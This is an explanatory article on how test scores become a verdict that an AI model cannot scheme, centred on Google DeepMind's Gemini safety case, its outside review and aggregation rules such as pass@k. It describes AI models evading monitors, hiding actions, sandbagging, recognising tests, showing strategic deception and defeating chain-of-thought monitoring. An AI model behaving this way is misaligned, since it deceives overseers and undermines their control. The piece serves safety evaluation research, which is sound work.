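# From scenario scores to the verdict that an AI model cannot scheme

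## What does it mean to say that a model cannot scheme?

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides that it is doing so. The models are mostly large language models, which produce text and, when connected to software tools, can also run code, send messages and change files. To find out whether a model is able to scheme, testers put it through many invented situations, score the results, and reduce the scores to one pass-or-fail statement. An inability verdict is the statement that the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm by scheming, whatever its goals.

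*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a scheming model as misaligned, covert and strategic. Misaligned means that its objectives differ from those its developers intended. Covert means that it conceals its objectives and abilities from the people overseeing it. Strategic means that it carries out plans of several steps, so a single hostile reply from a chatbot would not count. Earlier writers used the word only for a strategy that a model might follow during training. Balesni and colleagues extend it to behaviour that first appears after release, since they think much the same countermeasures apply.

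Developers use inability verdicts inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For scheming, Balesni and colleagues write the risk as a product:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

No factor exceeds 1, so the product is never larger than its smallest factor. If the probability that the model can scheme were 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be at most 1 in 1,000, even if the model had the worst possible goals and nobody tried to stop it. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning, and expect any actual numbers to be badly calibrated. The middle factor depends on the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues consider the science of those goals too young to support a safety case. An inability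 argument does not rely on that factor. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) credit Google DeepMind's argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro with avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are the intended ones.

The product can be small because the model is unable to scheme, or because it can scheme but is unable to do serious damage by scheming. Either inability would make an inability verdict true, so "the model cannot scheme" is a stronger claim than the verdict requires.

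### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and have released test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. A model can easily be able to do something without tending to do it. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical system that can find the best way to assign staff to tasks but regularly chooses a worse one because of a bias about age or gender. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires developers to examine propensities as well as capabilities, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

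The distinction determines how testers build a test for scheming. To measure propensity, they leave an opportunity open and watch whether the model takes it. Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* is a framework that tests in this way whether models pursue instrumental goals (goals, such as escaping oversight, that are useful for reaching many other goals). A model that doesn't take the opportunity may have no such goal, but Balesni and colleagues point out that it may also have believed it was being tested, or decided that the opportunity wasn't worth the risk of discovery.

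To measure capability, testers give the model a goal and a strong incentive to hide it, then see whether the model can carry it out. A refusal provides almost no evidence about capability because it shows reluctance, and a verdict that a model cannot scheme is supposed to hold even for a model with no reluctance.

### "At least some settings"

Balesni and colleagues call the basic ability scheming reasoning. A model has it if, given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, it can recognise that a party with opposing goals has power over its success through some form of oversight. The model must also be able to conclude that it should respond, and then do so by temporarily playing along, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing what the other party wants. They require only that the model can devise and carry out a scheme "in at least some settings".

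That phrase carries a good deal of logic. Call the full situation in which a model acts (task, instructions, tools, information and oversight) a context. A scenario is a context that testers build, and a run is one attempt by the model at one scenario. Let p(c) be the per-context success rate, the probability that the model succeeds on one run in context c, and let t be the rate that counts as being able to do it. Then:

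- The model has the capability if p(c) ≥ t for at least one context c.
- The model lacks the capability if p(c) < t for every context c.

Suppose a developer builds twenty scenarios that measure scheming reasoning and runs each of them ten times. The model fails every run in nineteen scenarios but succeeds in nine of the ten runs in the twentieth. Under the definition of Balesni and colleagues, this model has the capability, despite its failures in the other nineteen scenarios. If the model had also failed every run in the twentieth, the developer would have evidence from twenty scenarios for a claim about every context, including those nobody thought to test.

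Balesni and colleagues allow a narrower claim, that the model lacks scheming reasoning in the setting where the developer plans to use it. Their example is a deployment in which the model is not allowed to produce intermediate outputs, the working text that many models write before an answer. "Every context" then means only every context in that deployment.

They also grade the capability by how well overseers can see it. Visible scheming reasoning appears in the model's output, where a human or another AI system can easily detect it. Obfuscated reasoning also appears there, but a monitor could miss it. Hidden reasoning needs no visible output. A model limited to visible reasoning can scheme under the definition but may still be easy to stop, which is one way the verdict can hold when the stronger claim fails.

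### What "reliably" adds

The definition does not set t, but a value barely above zero would be too low. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, describes a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each word fragment at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a correct legal opinion. If any chance of success were enough, UNIFORM could do everything a language model can do.

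Single failures also mislead. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could get one vase right by luck or one wrong because of bad lighting. They propose a conditional account of capability, in which a model can do something, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More precisely, a model is able to do X when there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the relevant tasks, it succeeds at X if its output is best explained as directed at X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for sampling text from the model, and the software around it.

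Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when something relevant to the task changes, but not when something irrelevant does. A model told to answer 57 to every question gets 23 + 34 right without adding anything, but it still answers 57 when 23 is replaced with 24. In a scheming scenario where a monitor overlooked the model's action, testers can vary the oversight and see whether the model's behaviour changes in response. If it does not, the model probably escaped notice by accident.

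The conditional account also changes how to count failures, because Harding and Sharadin discard every output on which the model was not trying. If the model never attempted the assigned goal in twelve of the nineteen failed scenarios, those twelve drop out, and the record becomes one success in eight scenarios. They warn that the fewer attempts remain, the weaker the support for any claim about the ability.

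For Harding and Sharadin, how reliable a model must be depends on the capability. For an ordinary skill, the natural standard is success across a good range of tasks. For a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, they allow that a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. A developer testing for scheming therefore has to set t according to the harm, and a scheme that requires one undetected act calls for a lower t than one that requires fifty in a row.

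### Which contexts count

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model must succeed reliably across tasks to have an ability, but it only needs to do so under one favourable set of background conditions. The invented model's scheming in one scenario out of twenty can therefore count as evidence that it is able to scheme, if the scenarios differ in background conditions, or that it is not, if they differ in tasks.

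A model might succeed in only one of twenty scenarios. If the scenarios contain twenty different tasks under the same prompt and tools, the model has failed at nearly everything it tried, and on the conditional account it has a narrow capability but lacks the general one. If they contain much the same task under twenty different prompts and sets of tools, the testers have found a setup in which the model can do the task. They would need to try more tasks with that setup, but if the model keeps succeeding, it has the general capability, and the nineteen failures show only that the other setups did not elicit it. Real suites vary both the tasks and the setups, so the number of successes alone cannot show whether the model has the general capability.

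The conditional account has a known weakness. If training were so thorough that a model never tried to produce hate speech, even under hostile prompting, many people would say the training had removed the ability. Yet the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin concede the problem and mention an amendment that ties ability to the actions practically available to the model. For ordinary safety training, though, the original account is still the right one for an inability argument. Such training mostly changes how often a model tries, and a verdict meant to hold whatever the model's goals cannot depend on the model not trying.

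Romero-Alvarado and colleagues work with a different picture, from the statistics of educational testing. They treat a capability as a hidden level, θ, and each task as having a difficulty, b. The probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply success falls off as difficulty rises. With a = 1, a model whose level equals the difficulty succeeds half the time; three units below, it succeeds about 5% of the time. The curve approaches zero and never reaches it, so on this model "cannot" always means "below a line that somebody drew".

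In this picture, the meaning of the one success in twenty also depends on how hard that scenario was. If it was the easiest, the pattern is what low capability would produce. If it was among the hardest, low capability is a poor explanation of the nineteen failures, and reluctance or a fault in the scenarios becomes more likely. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. They tested traits such as risk aversion, not scheming, but their result is a reason to doubt that a raw score measures only ability.

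### From one run to harm in deployment

Balesni and colleagues describe capability testing in four stages. Evaluators map the capabilities that could lead to harm, choose tasks that measure them, run the tasks to estimate how likely the model is to solve each, and combine the estimates. They note that evaluators usually leave the map and the probabilities implicit. If we start from a single result and add the move to the real world, the inference has five steps, each with its own assumption.

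1. Run. The tester scores one attempt as a success or a failure. The assumption is that the score is right and reflects what the model was able to do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why it might not: unstable text generation, ambiguous wording, or software that misreads the answer.
2. Scenario. From the ten runs the tester estimates a per-context success rate. The assumption is that the runs are separate attempts under the same conditions, and that there are enough of them. Ten failures are compatible with a rate somewhat above zero.
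3. Suite of scenarios. An aggregation rule turns the twenty rates into one result. The assumption is that the rule preserves what matters for harm. For the invented model the average is 4.5% and the best scenario 90%; other rules, such as pass@k (the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds), give other figures.
4. Capability. The tester infers what the model can do in contexts outside the suite. This assumes good coverage, meaning that the scenarios represent those contexts well. It also assumes sufficient elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance, and that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.
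5. Harm in deployment. From the missing capability the developer infers that the model will not cause serious harm by scheming. The assumption is that such harm requires the capability, and that the system in use is the one that the testers examined.

The fifth step can fail even when the first four are sound. Balesni and colleagues describe a malicious person who trains a model further so that it carries out a harmful plan it could never have devised itself. They do not call this scheming, but they think a full safety case has to address it. It is also not always clear what counts as the system. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model and treat prompts, filters and tools as background conditions. Barrett and colleagues could not tell from DeepMind's document whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

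A success needs far fewer assumptions along this chain than a failure does. If the scoring is right and the model was trying, nine successes in ten runs of the twentieth scenario show that the model has a capability in that context, without any assumption about coverage. They don't establish whether anything like that context occurs in deployment or how much damage the model could do there. The nineteen failures count towards an inability verdict only if the assumptions hold at every step.

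## How did Google DeepMind turn test scores into a verdict, and did it hold up?

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, published a safety case about scheming. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming when the company used it internally. Their evidence came from two suites of tests. One measures stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. The other measures situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment, and to use that knowledge. Google DeepMind has since run both suites on newer models, and in April 2026 Barrett and colleagues published an outside review of the original case.

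### One missing ability is enough

Phuong and colleagues argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. They then argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. Let H stand for the ability to cause severe harm, S for top human-level stealth and A for basic situational awareness. The argument is:

1. H requires both S and A.
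2. The model lacks S or lacks A.
3. Therefore the model lacks H.

The "or" in line 2 makes the verdict easier to defend. A model could do well on every awareness test and still receive the verdict, as long as it failed the stealth tests. P(H) can be no larger than the smaller of P(S) and P(A). Suppose that, after testing, a developer gives the model a 10% chance of having top human-level stealth and a 30% chance of having basic situational awareness. The chance that it can cause severe harm is then at most 10%. Multiplying the two figures to get 3% would be justified only if the two judgements could not be wrong for the same reason. A fault in the test software, or a model that underperforms on purpose, would make the results of both suites unreliable.

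The 10% limit also holds only if line 1 is true. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that severe harm does not require both abilities, the limit rises to 30%, and better test results cannot bring it below 20%.

Phuong and colleagues support line 1 by looking at how the harm would come about. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three routes from their work, in which a model could sabotage code, research or people's decisions. Phuong and colleagues base the required level of stealth on an analogy with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their employer, so an AI model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. For situational awareness, they appeal to expert consensus and cite two earlier works on how a misaligned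 model might come to deceive its developers.

### From fifty runs to "solved"

Google DeepMind calls each scenario in the suites a challenge. It gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each one. The model ran inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and prompts it to reason and reflect while it works. Google DeepMind then reported a normalised score for each challenge and the number of challenges "solved" in each suite.

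For these two suites, the report does not include the number of successes out of 50 attempts needed for a challenge to count as "solved". It does include exact rules for other risks. In cybersecurity, a challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. For research engineering, Google DeepMind takes the best score out of 16 attempts on most tasks. A model that succeeded in 5 out of 50 attempts would have solved the challenge under the cybersecurity rule, but not under a rule that required success in most attempts.

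Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) singles out three awareness challenges that no earlier model could "consistently" solve. This wording suggests that a model must succeed more than once to get credit for a stealth or awareness challenge, so an earlier model may have occasionally solved these three without getting credit.

The meaning of a low count depends on the scoring rule. A rule that credits a single success is cautious when testing for a dangerous ability, because it counts the ability as present even if the model rarely shows it. A rule that requires consistency excludes those rare successes, so a reader who sees "3 of 11" cannot tell whether the model failed the other eight every time or succeeded in a third of its attempts at them.

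### From "solved" to a verdict

The next threshold turns a suite's results into a claim about the ability, and it differs by suite. For stealth, Phuong and colleagues compare the model with people who attempted the same tasks. If the model does worse than those people, they conclude that it lacks top human-level stealth. For situational awareness, they make no human comparison and conclude that the model lacks the ability if it fails the tasks.

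Phuong and colleagues warn that their human baselines are few and noisy, and that readers should take them "with a pinch of salt". This matters little while models score low, because a model that does clearly worse than a handful of ordinary people also does worse than the best people. It becomes a serious problem once a model scores above the baseline, because testers then need to know how good those people were.

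They also describe their thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". Barrett and colleagues list the same problem among the defeaters, the specific doubts that undermine a step of a safety case if left unanswered. They worry that the pass rate for situational awareness is too low. But if this is the success rate at which a model counts as aware, a low threshold is the cautious choice because more models would meet it.

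Both claims then feed into a company-wide procedure. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It can set an alert threshold below a critical level. If a model stays under that threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next round of testing will not reach the critical level either, so the verdict on one model also covers untested successors. Phuong and colleagues limited their own case to immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that during those months the company is working to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, while the safety case depends on the models lacking those abilities.

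The whole path from score to verdict is visible in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it over the alert threshold. The company then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model solved none from start to finish, and the experts concluded that it had not reached the critical level. For stealth and situational awareness, the company had published no comparable number, and it wrote that the research was too young to attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to these tests. The counts informed a judgement, but no published rule specified which count would lead to which verdict.

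### What the reviewers found in the tests

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and attacking safety cases that breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A case passes when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had co-written the method's manifesto. The team also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter developers' tendency to confirm what they already believe.

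Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven awareness tests follow one pattern. In each, a setting in the model's own environment prevents it from finishing its task, and the test measures whether the model notices and responds. Of the other two, one concerns a faulty tool and the other concerns information in log files. They therefore count about three distinct tests. A model that fails one of the nine will probably fail many of the others for the same reason, so failing all eleven is much weaker evidence than failing eleven unrelated tests would be.

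They also doubt that the tests isolate awareness. A model could understand its situation well and still fail because it gives up early or handles tools badly. Phuong and colleagues themselves divide situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and how people deploy them, using those facts to reach a goal, and seeking out new information. The suite mostly measures one way of using those facts. It also tests the model mostly in single sessions, so it would not detect awareness that builds up in the model's memory over weeks of work.

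The five stealth tests vary more, but the reviewers give significant weight to only two. Cover Your Tracks measures whether a model can conceal something from start to finish, which combines several covert skills. Classifier Evasion measures whether it can evade an active monitoring system. A model with top human-level stealth should do much better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

In Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works as a customer support agent. It gains points for resolving tickets and loses points when a separate system detects that it has broken a rule. A model could fail this test through poor planning as easily as through poor stealth. The last two tests, Oversight Pattern and Decision Sabotage, are weaker still as measures of stealth. In Decision Sabotage, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection, but the reviewers think this result reflects persuasion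 more than concealment. They count both tests as weak evidence against the inability claim.

To weigh the evidence, the reviewers used confirmation theory. For a claim C and a result E, they asked how much more expected E would be if C were true than if it were false. One way to express the comparison is the likelihood ratio:

P(E, if C is true) / P(E, if C is false)

Take some invented numbers. A model without top human-level stealth might fail Cover Your Tracks 90% of the time, and a model with it 30% of the time. Failure then has a ratio of 3 in favour of inability. On Strategic Rule Breaking, a stealthy model that plans badly might fail 60% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.5. Barrett and colleagues published no such figures, because they found the inputs too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They graded the support in words instead:

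| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse on them than people do | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

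The evidence is moderate for claims about what the model did on the tests and weak for claims about what it could do in deployment. On stealth, the reviewers moderately accept that the tasks measure relevant skills, but they doubt that the results apply to real use, where tools, memory and permissions could make up for a skill the model lacks on its own. On situational awareness, the evidence weakens even before deployment is considered, because the reviewers don't think failing these particular tasks shows much about awareness in general.

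These grades are the judgement of two people, who said the exercise helped them think but its output was not directly useful. The overlap among the awareness tests is easier to check, because anyone can read the task descriptions and see whether nine of them require the same thing.

### What they found in the argument

Better tests would not settle line 1 of the argument, that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues think it is unproven. Phuong and colleagues describe their support for it as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with employees. They counter the analogy with two accidents in which a single change got through ordinary controls and did enormous damage, without anyone having to hide anything. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers,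 with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

How far these cases refute line 1 depends on the meaning of severe harm, which Phuong and colleagues did not define. The reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The Knight Capital case falls below it. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and it could argue that the CrowdStrike failure does not qualify either. Even so, the CrowdStrike failure shows that ordinary review can let a dangerous change through when it looks routine. A model trying to cause such a failure would also have to make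 its change look routine, which takes some stealth but may not take as much as the most skilled human saboteur has.

The reviewers also doubt that the model must supply the two abilities. Its instructions may contain facts about the deployment that it could not have worked out, and the surrounding software may combine many harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. They described a realistic deployment with eleven components, including memory, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. Phuong and colleagues had tested only one of these, the language model.

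The guidance that the reviewers follow discourages arguments that rely on an "or", as line 2 does, because a developer often needs both halves to be confident in the conclusion. The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind show that a model lacks stealth and also lacks situational awareness. Under that stricter rule, a model would no longer qualify for the verdict once it did well enough on either suite. The stricter rule would also protect against an error in line 1. If stealth alone turned out to be enough for severe harm, failures on the awareness tests would not show that the model was safe, but a developer who had shown both inabilities would still have evidence that it lacked stealth.

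Phuong and colleagues had raised many of these doubts themselves. They noted that a model might write code too advanced for people to follow, act faster than its overseers, or get more chances to do harm than an employee does, and so need less stealth. Companies might supervise AI less closely than they supervise people, because it produces too much code to review or because close supervision is expensive. They conceded that the test tasks might be too hard or too specific, so that failure on them would reveal little about sabotage of code or research, and that better scaffolds might later raise the scores. They still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers complain that Phuong and colleagues neither estimated the size of the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

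Despite the review's method, Barrett and colleagues praise the case's clear structure, its thoughtful tests and the decision to release the tests openly. They call the case unusually explicit about its weak points and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research, so they judged it by the standard for a release decision. If it was only research, some of their demands, such as a formal log of hazards, go beyond what the paper set out to provide. The doubts about line 1 and the awareness tests apply either way.

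### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. The report refers to five stealth tests in its section on threats but four in its section on methods. Of the original five, only Decision Sabotage is not named in the results and transcripts, so it is probably the one the company left out.

The relevant critical level was then called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. A model reached it if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra protections, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Level 2 applied if the company could not rule this out even with people or software monitoring the model's output. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

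Google DeepMind based its verdict mainly on a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently improve on that model's scores, and in many cases it scored lower. It did much worse than the earlier models on Oversight Pattern but made notable gains on two awareness challenges. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro had been below the line, a model that was no better overall would be below it too. This reasoning is sound if the earlier verdict was sound, but it adds no independent support. If Phuong and colleagues had put the line in the wrong place, the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro would rest on the same mistake.

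The verdict also affected how the company read other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts agreed that such deception could affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". An inability verdict is supposed to be used this way, but here Google DeepMind relied on tests with no formal acceptance criteria to discount a worrying finding about the model's behaviour.

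The transcripts complicate the awareness result because in several of them Gemini 3 Pro showed that it knew it was a language model in an artificial environment. In one, it wrote that its task was probably a test. Google DeepMind found no case in which the model had deliberately underperformed. Phuong and colleagues divide situational awareness into parts, and this kind of knowledge belongs to the first, which the suite hardly measures, so a model can have it and still score 3 out of 11.

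### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the word "consistently"

Three months later, in February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in a mode called Deep Think, succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness challenges (Max Tokens, Context Size Mod and Oversight Frequency) that no earlier model had solved consistently. The company said the model had not reached the alert threshold because its performance on the other challenges was "inconsistent". Its stealth performance was similar to that of Gemini 3 Pro.

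The model card gives neither a total for each suite nor a success rate for the other eight challenges. If "solved" means the same in both reports, Gemini 3 Pro had solved three others. If Gemini 3.1 Pro still solves those, its total is six of the eleven, but "inconsistent" could also mean that it no longer solves some of them. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary.

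The reviewers' analysis of the awareness suite makes these results more worrying. The two tests that don't fit the common pattern involve a faulty tool and log files, so Max Tokens, Context Size Mod and Oversight Frequency must be among the nine that measure much the same ability. This overlap weakened the case for inability in 2025, because failing all nine was little more evidence than failing one. Now that Gemini 3.1 Pro has near-perfect scores on three of the nine, the overlap makes it more likely that the model has the ability. If the nine challenges really are one task in different settings, the model can do that task, and its uneven results elsewhere show that it does better in some settings than in others.

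This does not mean that the model had full basic situational awareness, which covers more than the nine challenges measure. Google DeepMind could also reply that a model which notices a limit in one setting but misses it in another has only part of the ability, and that real scheming would require that ability in settings the model cannot choose. That is reasonable, but it departs from Balesni and colleagues' definition of scheming reasoning, which requires success only "in at least some settings". Requiring consistency across challenges makes it easier to conclude that a model cannot scheme.

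For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the dispute may not have changed the outcome. The critical level requires both stealth and situational awareness, and stealth scores had barely changed. Google DeepMind could have concluded from those scores alone that the model had not reached the level, since the original argument requires a model to lack only one of the two abilities. But once situational awareness improves, the verdict depends entirely on the stealth suite, and therefore on the two stealth tests to which the reviewers gave real weight.

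### A tracked level, and the meaning of "cannot rule out"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's rules for severe risks, came out in April, the same month as the outside review. It introduced tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical levels and cover harm that is significant but less than severe. One of them, the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, has nearly the same definition as the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, including the phrase "cannot rule out". The framework drops the stricter Level 2, and its critical levels for severe misalignment risk now concern a model's ability to automate or accelerate AI research.

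The same description of a model's abilities therefore ranks lower than before and carries lighter requirements. Unlike a critical level, a tracked level requires no full safety case and has no alert threshold. But reaching the level now has definite consequences, which the exploratory version lacked. Google DeepMind commits to periodically assessing the remaining risk from misalignment, including the risk from its own internal use of the model. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (its working text) in high-risk uses.

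Google DeepMind can still deploy a model at the tracked level if it judges either that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. It must also consider the security around the model adequate. Judging the model's propensities means asking about its goals, which the inability argument was meant to avoid.

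An inability verdict needs evidence that the model lacks an ability, so weak evidence makes for a weak verdict. Under the tracked level's "cannot rule out" standard, weak evidence of inability should count towards reaching the level, because the company has not ruled much out. Google DeepMind had already applied this principle at its critical levels. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind explains that it adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a level, it labels the model accordingly and adds protections. It did this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for the risk of chemical and biological weapons, until further analysis convinced the company that the model was below the level.

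Together, the rule and the reviewers' grades raise doubts about the earlier verdicts. Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either ability in deployment. Someone who accepts that assessment could say that the company never had enough evidence to rule out the risk. Google DeepMind evidently thought it did. The two sides agree on the scores but disagree about how much doubt can remain when a risk is "ruled out". The framework contains no number that would settle this, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in it that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

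### Gemini 4 Argon

The original safety case relied on two suites of capability tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a long chapter on loss of control, which contains an assessment against the tracked level, an overall assessment of loss-of-control risks with its key assumptions set out separately, and an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach. The argument now includes how the model tends to behave as well as what it can do.

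Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that the frontier safety assessment in the model card "cannot rule out various thresholds". An inability verdict requires ruling out at least one of the two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. If the Stealth and Situational Awareness level is among the thresholds that could not be ruled out, Google DeepMind's framework no longer lets the company justify release by the model's inability, and the decision has to depend on safeguards or on the model's propensities. Mowshowitz also found that Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models, and complained that many scores came without enough explanation to interpret them.

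According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*, Google first gave access only to a small group of testers while it worked with the US government, and it monitors the model's chain of thought and actions so that it can stop the model when necessary. The framework gives this kind of monitoring as its example of a safeguard. Mowshowitz interprets the safety report as showing that Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a reason to, but that it then performs worse on hard tasks. The monitoring would therefore be more dependable against harm that requires difficult reasoning than against harm that a capable model could do with little thought.

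## What do averages, worst cases and pass-at-k say about the same results?

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges, a count that summarizes 550 runs. It could have used the same runs to report the average success rate, the highest success rate on any challenge, or the chance of at least one success in ten tries. Each of these four summaries uses a different aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can change which of two models appears more dangerous.

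### Six rules and the claims they support

A suite has M scenarios, and p_i is the model's per-context success rate in scenario i. We assume for now that the testers know every p_i exactly.

| Rule | Formula | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | sum of w_i × p_i, with weights w_i that add up to 1 | How often a single try succeeds, if contexts occur in the proportions w_i |
| Maximum | largest p_i | Whether the model can do it in at least one tested context |
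| Upper quantile, such as 90% | the rate that 90% of scenarios do not exceed | How well the model does in its better contexts, leaving out the most extreme |
| Share above a cut-off | share of scenarios with p_i ≥ t | How widely the model can do it with reliability t |
| Pass@k | average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k | How often at least one of k tries at a scenario succeeds |
| Pass^k ("pass hat k") | average of p_i^k | How often all k tries at a scenario succeed |

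The maximum comes closest to Balesni and colleagues' definition, under which success in one context is enough.

A low mean cannot show that the model lacks the capability in every tested context, but it does limit how high the rate in any one context can be. With equal weights, a mean of 1% over twenty scenarios implies that no single rate exceeds 20%, because the twenty rates add up to 20%. Equal weights assume that every tested context is equally common in deployment. If half of real use resembled one scenario, that scenario should get half the weight.

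An upper quantile is less sensitive than the maximum to one odd scenario, but a small suite is only large enough to estimate a moderate quantile. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers models that answer a million queries, so even a one-in-a-million query matters. A suite of twenty scenarios can't be expected to contain such a query, so the paper extrapolates from the ten highest scores in a test.

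Pass@k and pass^k are the two extremes of a more general measure, G-Pass@k, which *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes as the chance that at least a chosen share of k tries succeed. It equals pass@k when one success is enough and pass^k when every try must succeed. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. A large gap between them means that the model can sometimes do a task, but not reliably.

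### Two models with the same average

In an invented example, Model A succeeds 20% of the time in one of twenty scenarios and never in the others, while Model B succeeds 1% of the time in each of the twenty.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 1% | 1% |
| Scenarios solved at a 50% cut-off | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Scenarios solved at a 5% cut-off | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
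| Scenarios solved at a 0.5% cut-off | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Maximum | 20% | 1% |
| 90% quantile | 0% | 1% |
| Average pass@10 | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Average pass^2 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| At least one success anywhere in 200 runs (ten per scenario) | 89.3% | 86.6% |

A developer who published only the mean and the number of scenarios solved at a 50% cut-off would report identical results for the two models. Model A is twenty times as capable as model B when measured by the maximum, but about half as capable when measured by average pass@10.

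The order reverses because pass@10 counts a scenario only once, however many of its runs succeed. If testers run each scenario ten times, each model will succeed twice on average in the 200 runs, but model A's successes all fall in one scenario, while model B's usually fall in different ones. Model A has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8^10 = 89.3% in its one scenario and zero elsewhere, so its average over the twenty is 4.5%. Model B has 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% in every scenario. As k increases, model A's average cannot exceed 5%, while model B's approaches 100%.

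Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give a general account of this effect. They draw a curve, G(τ), for the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ, and prove that

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

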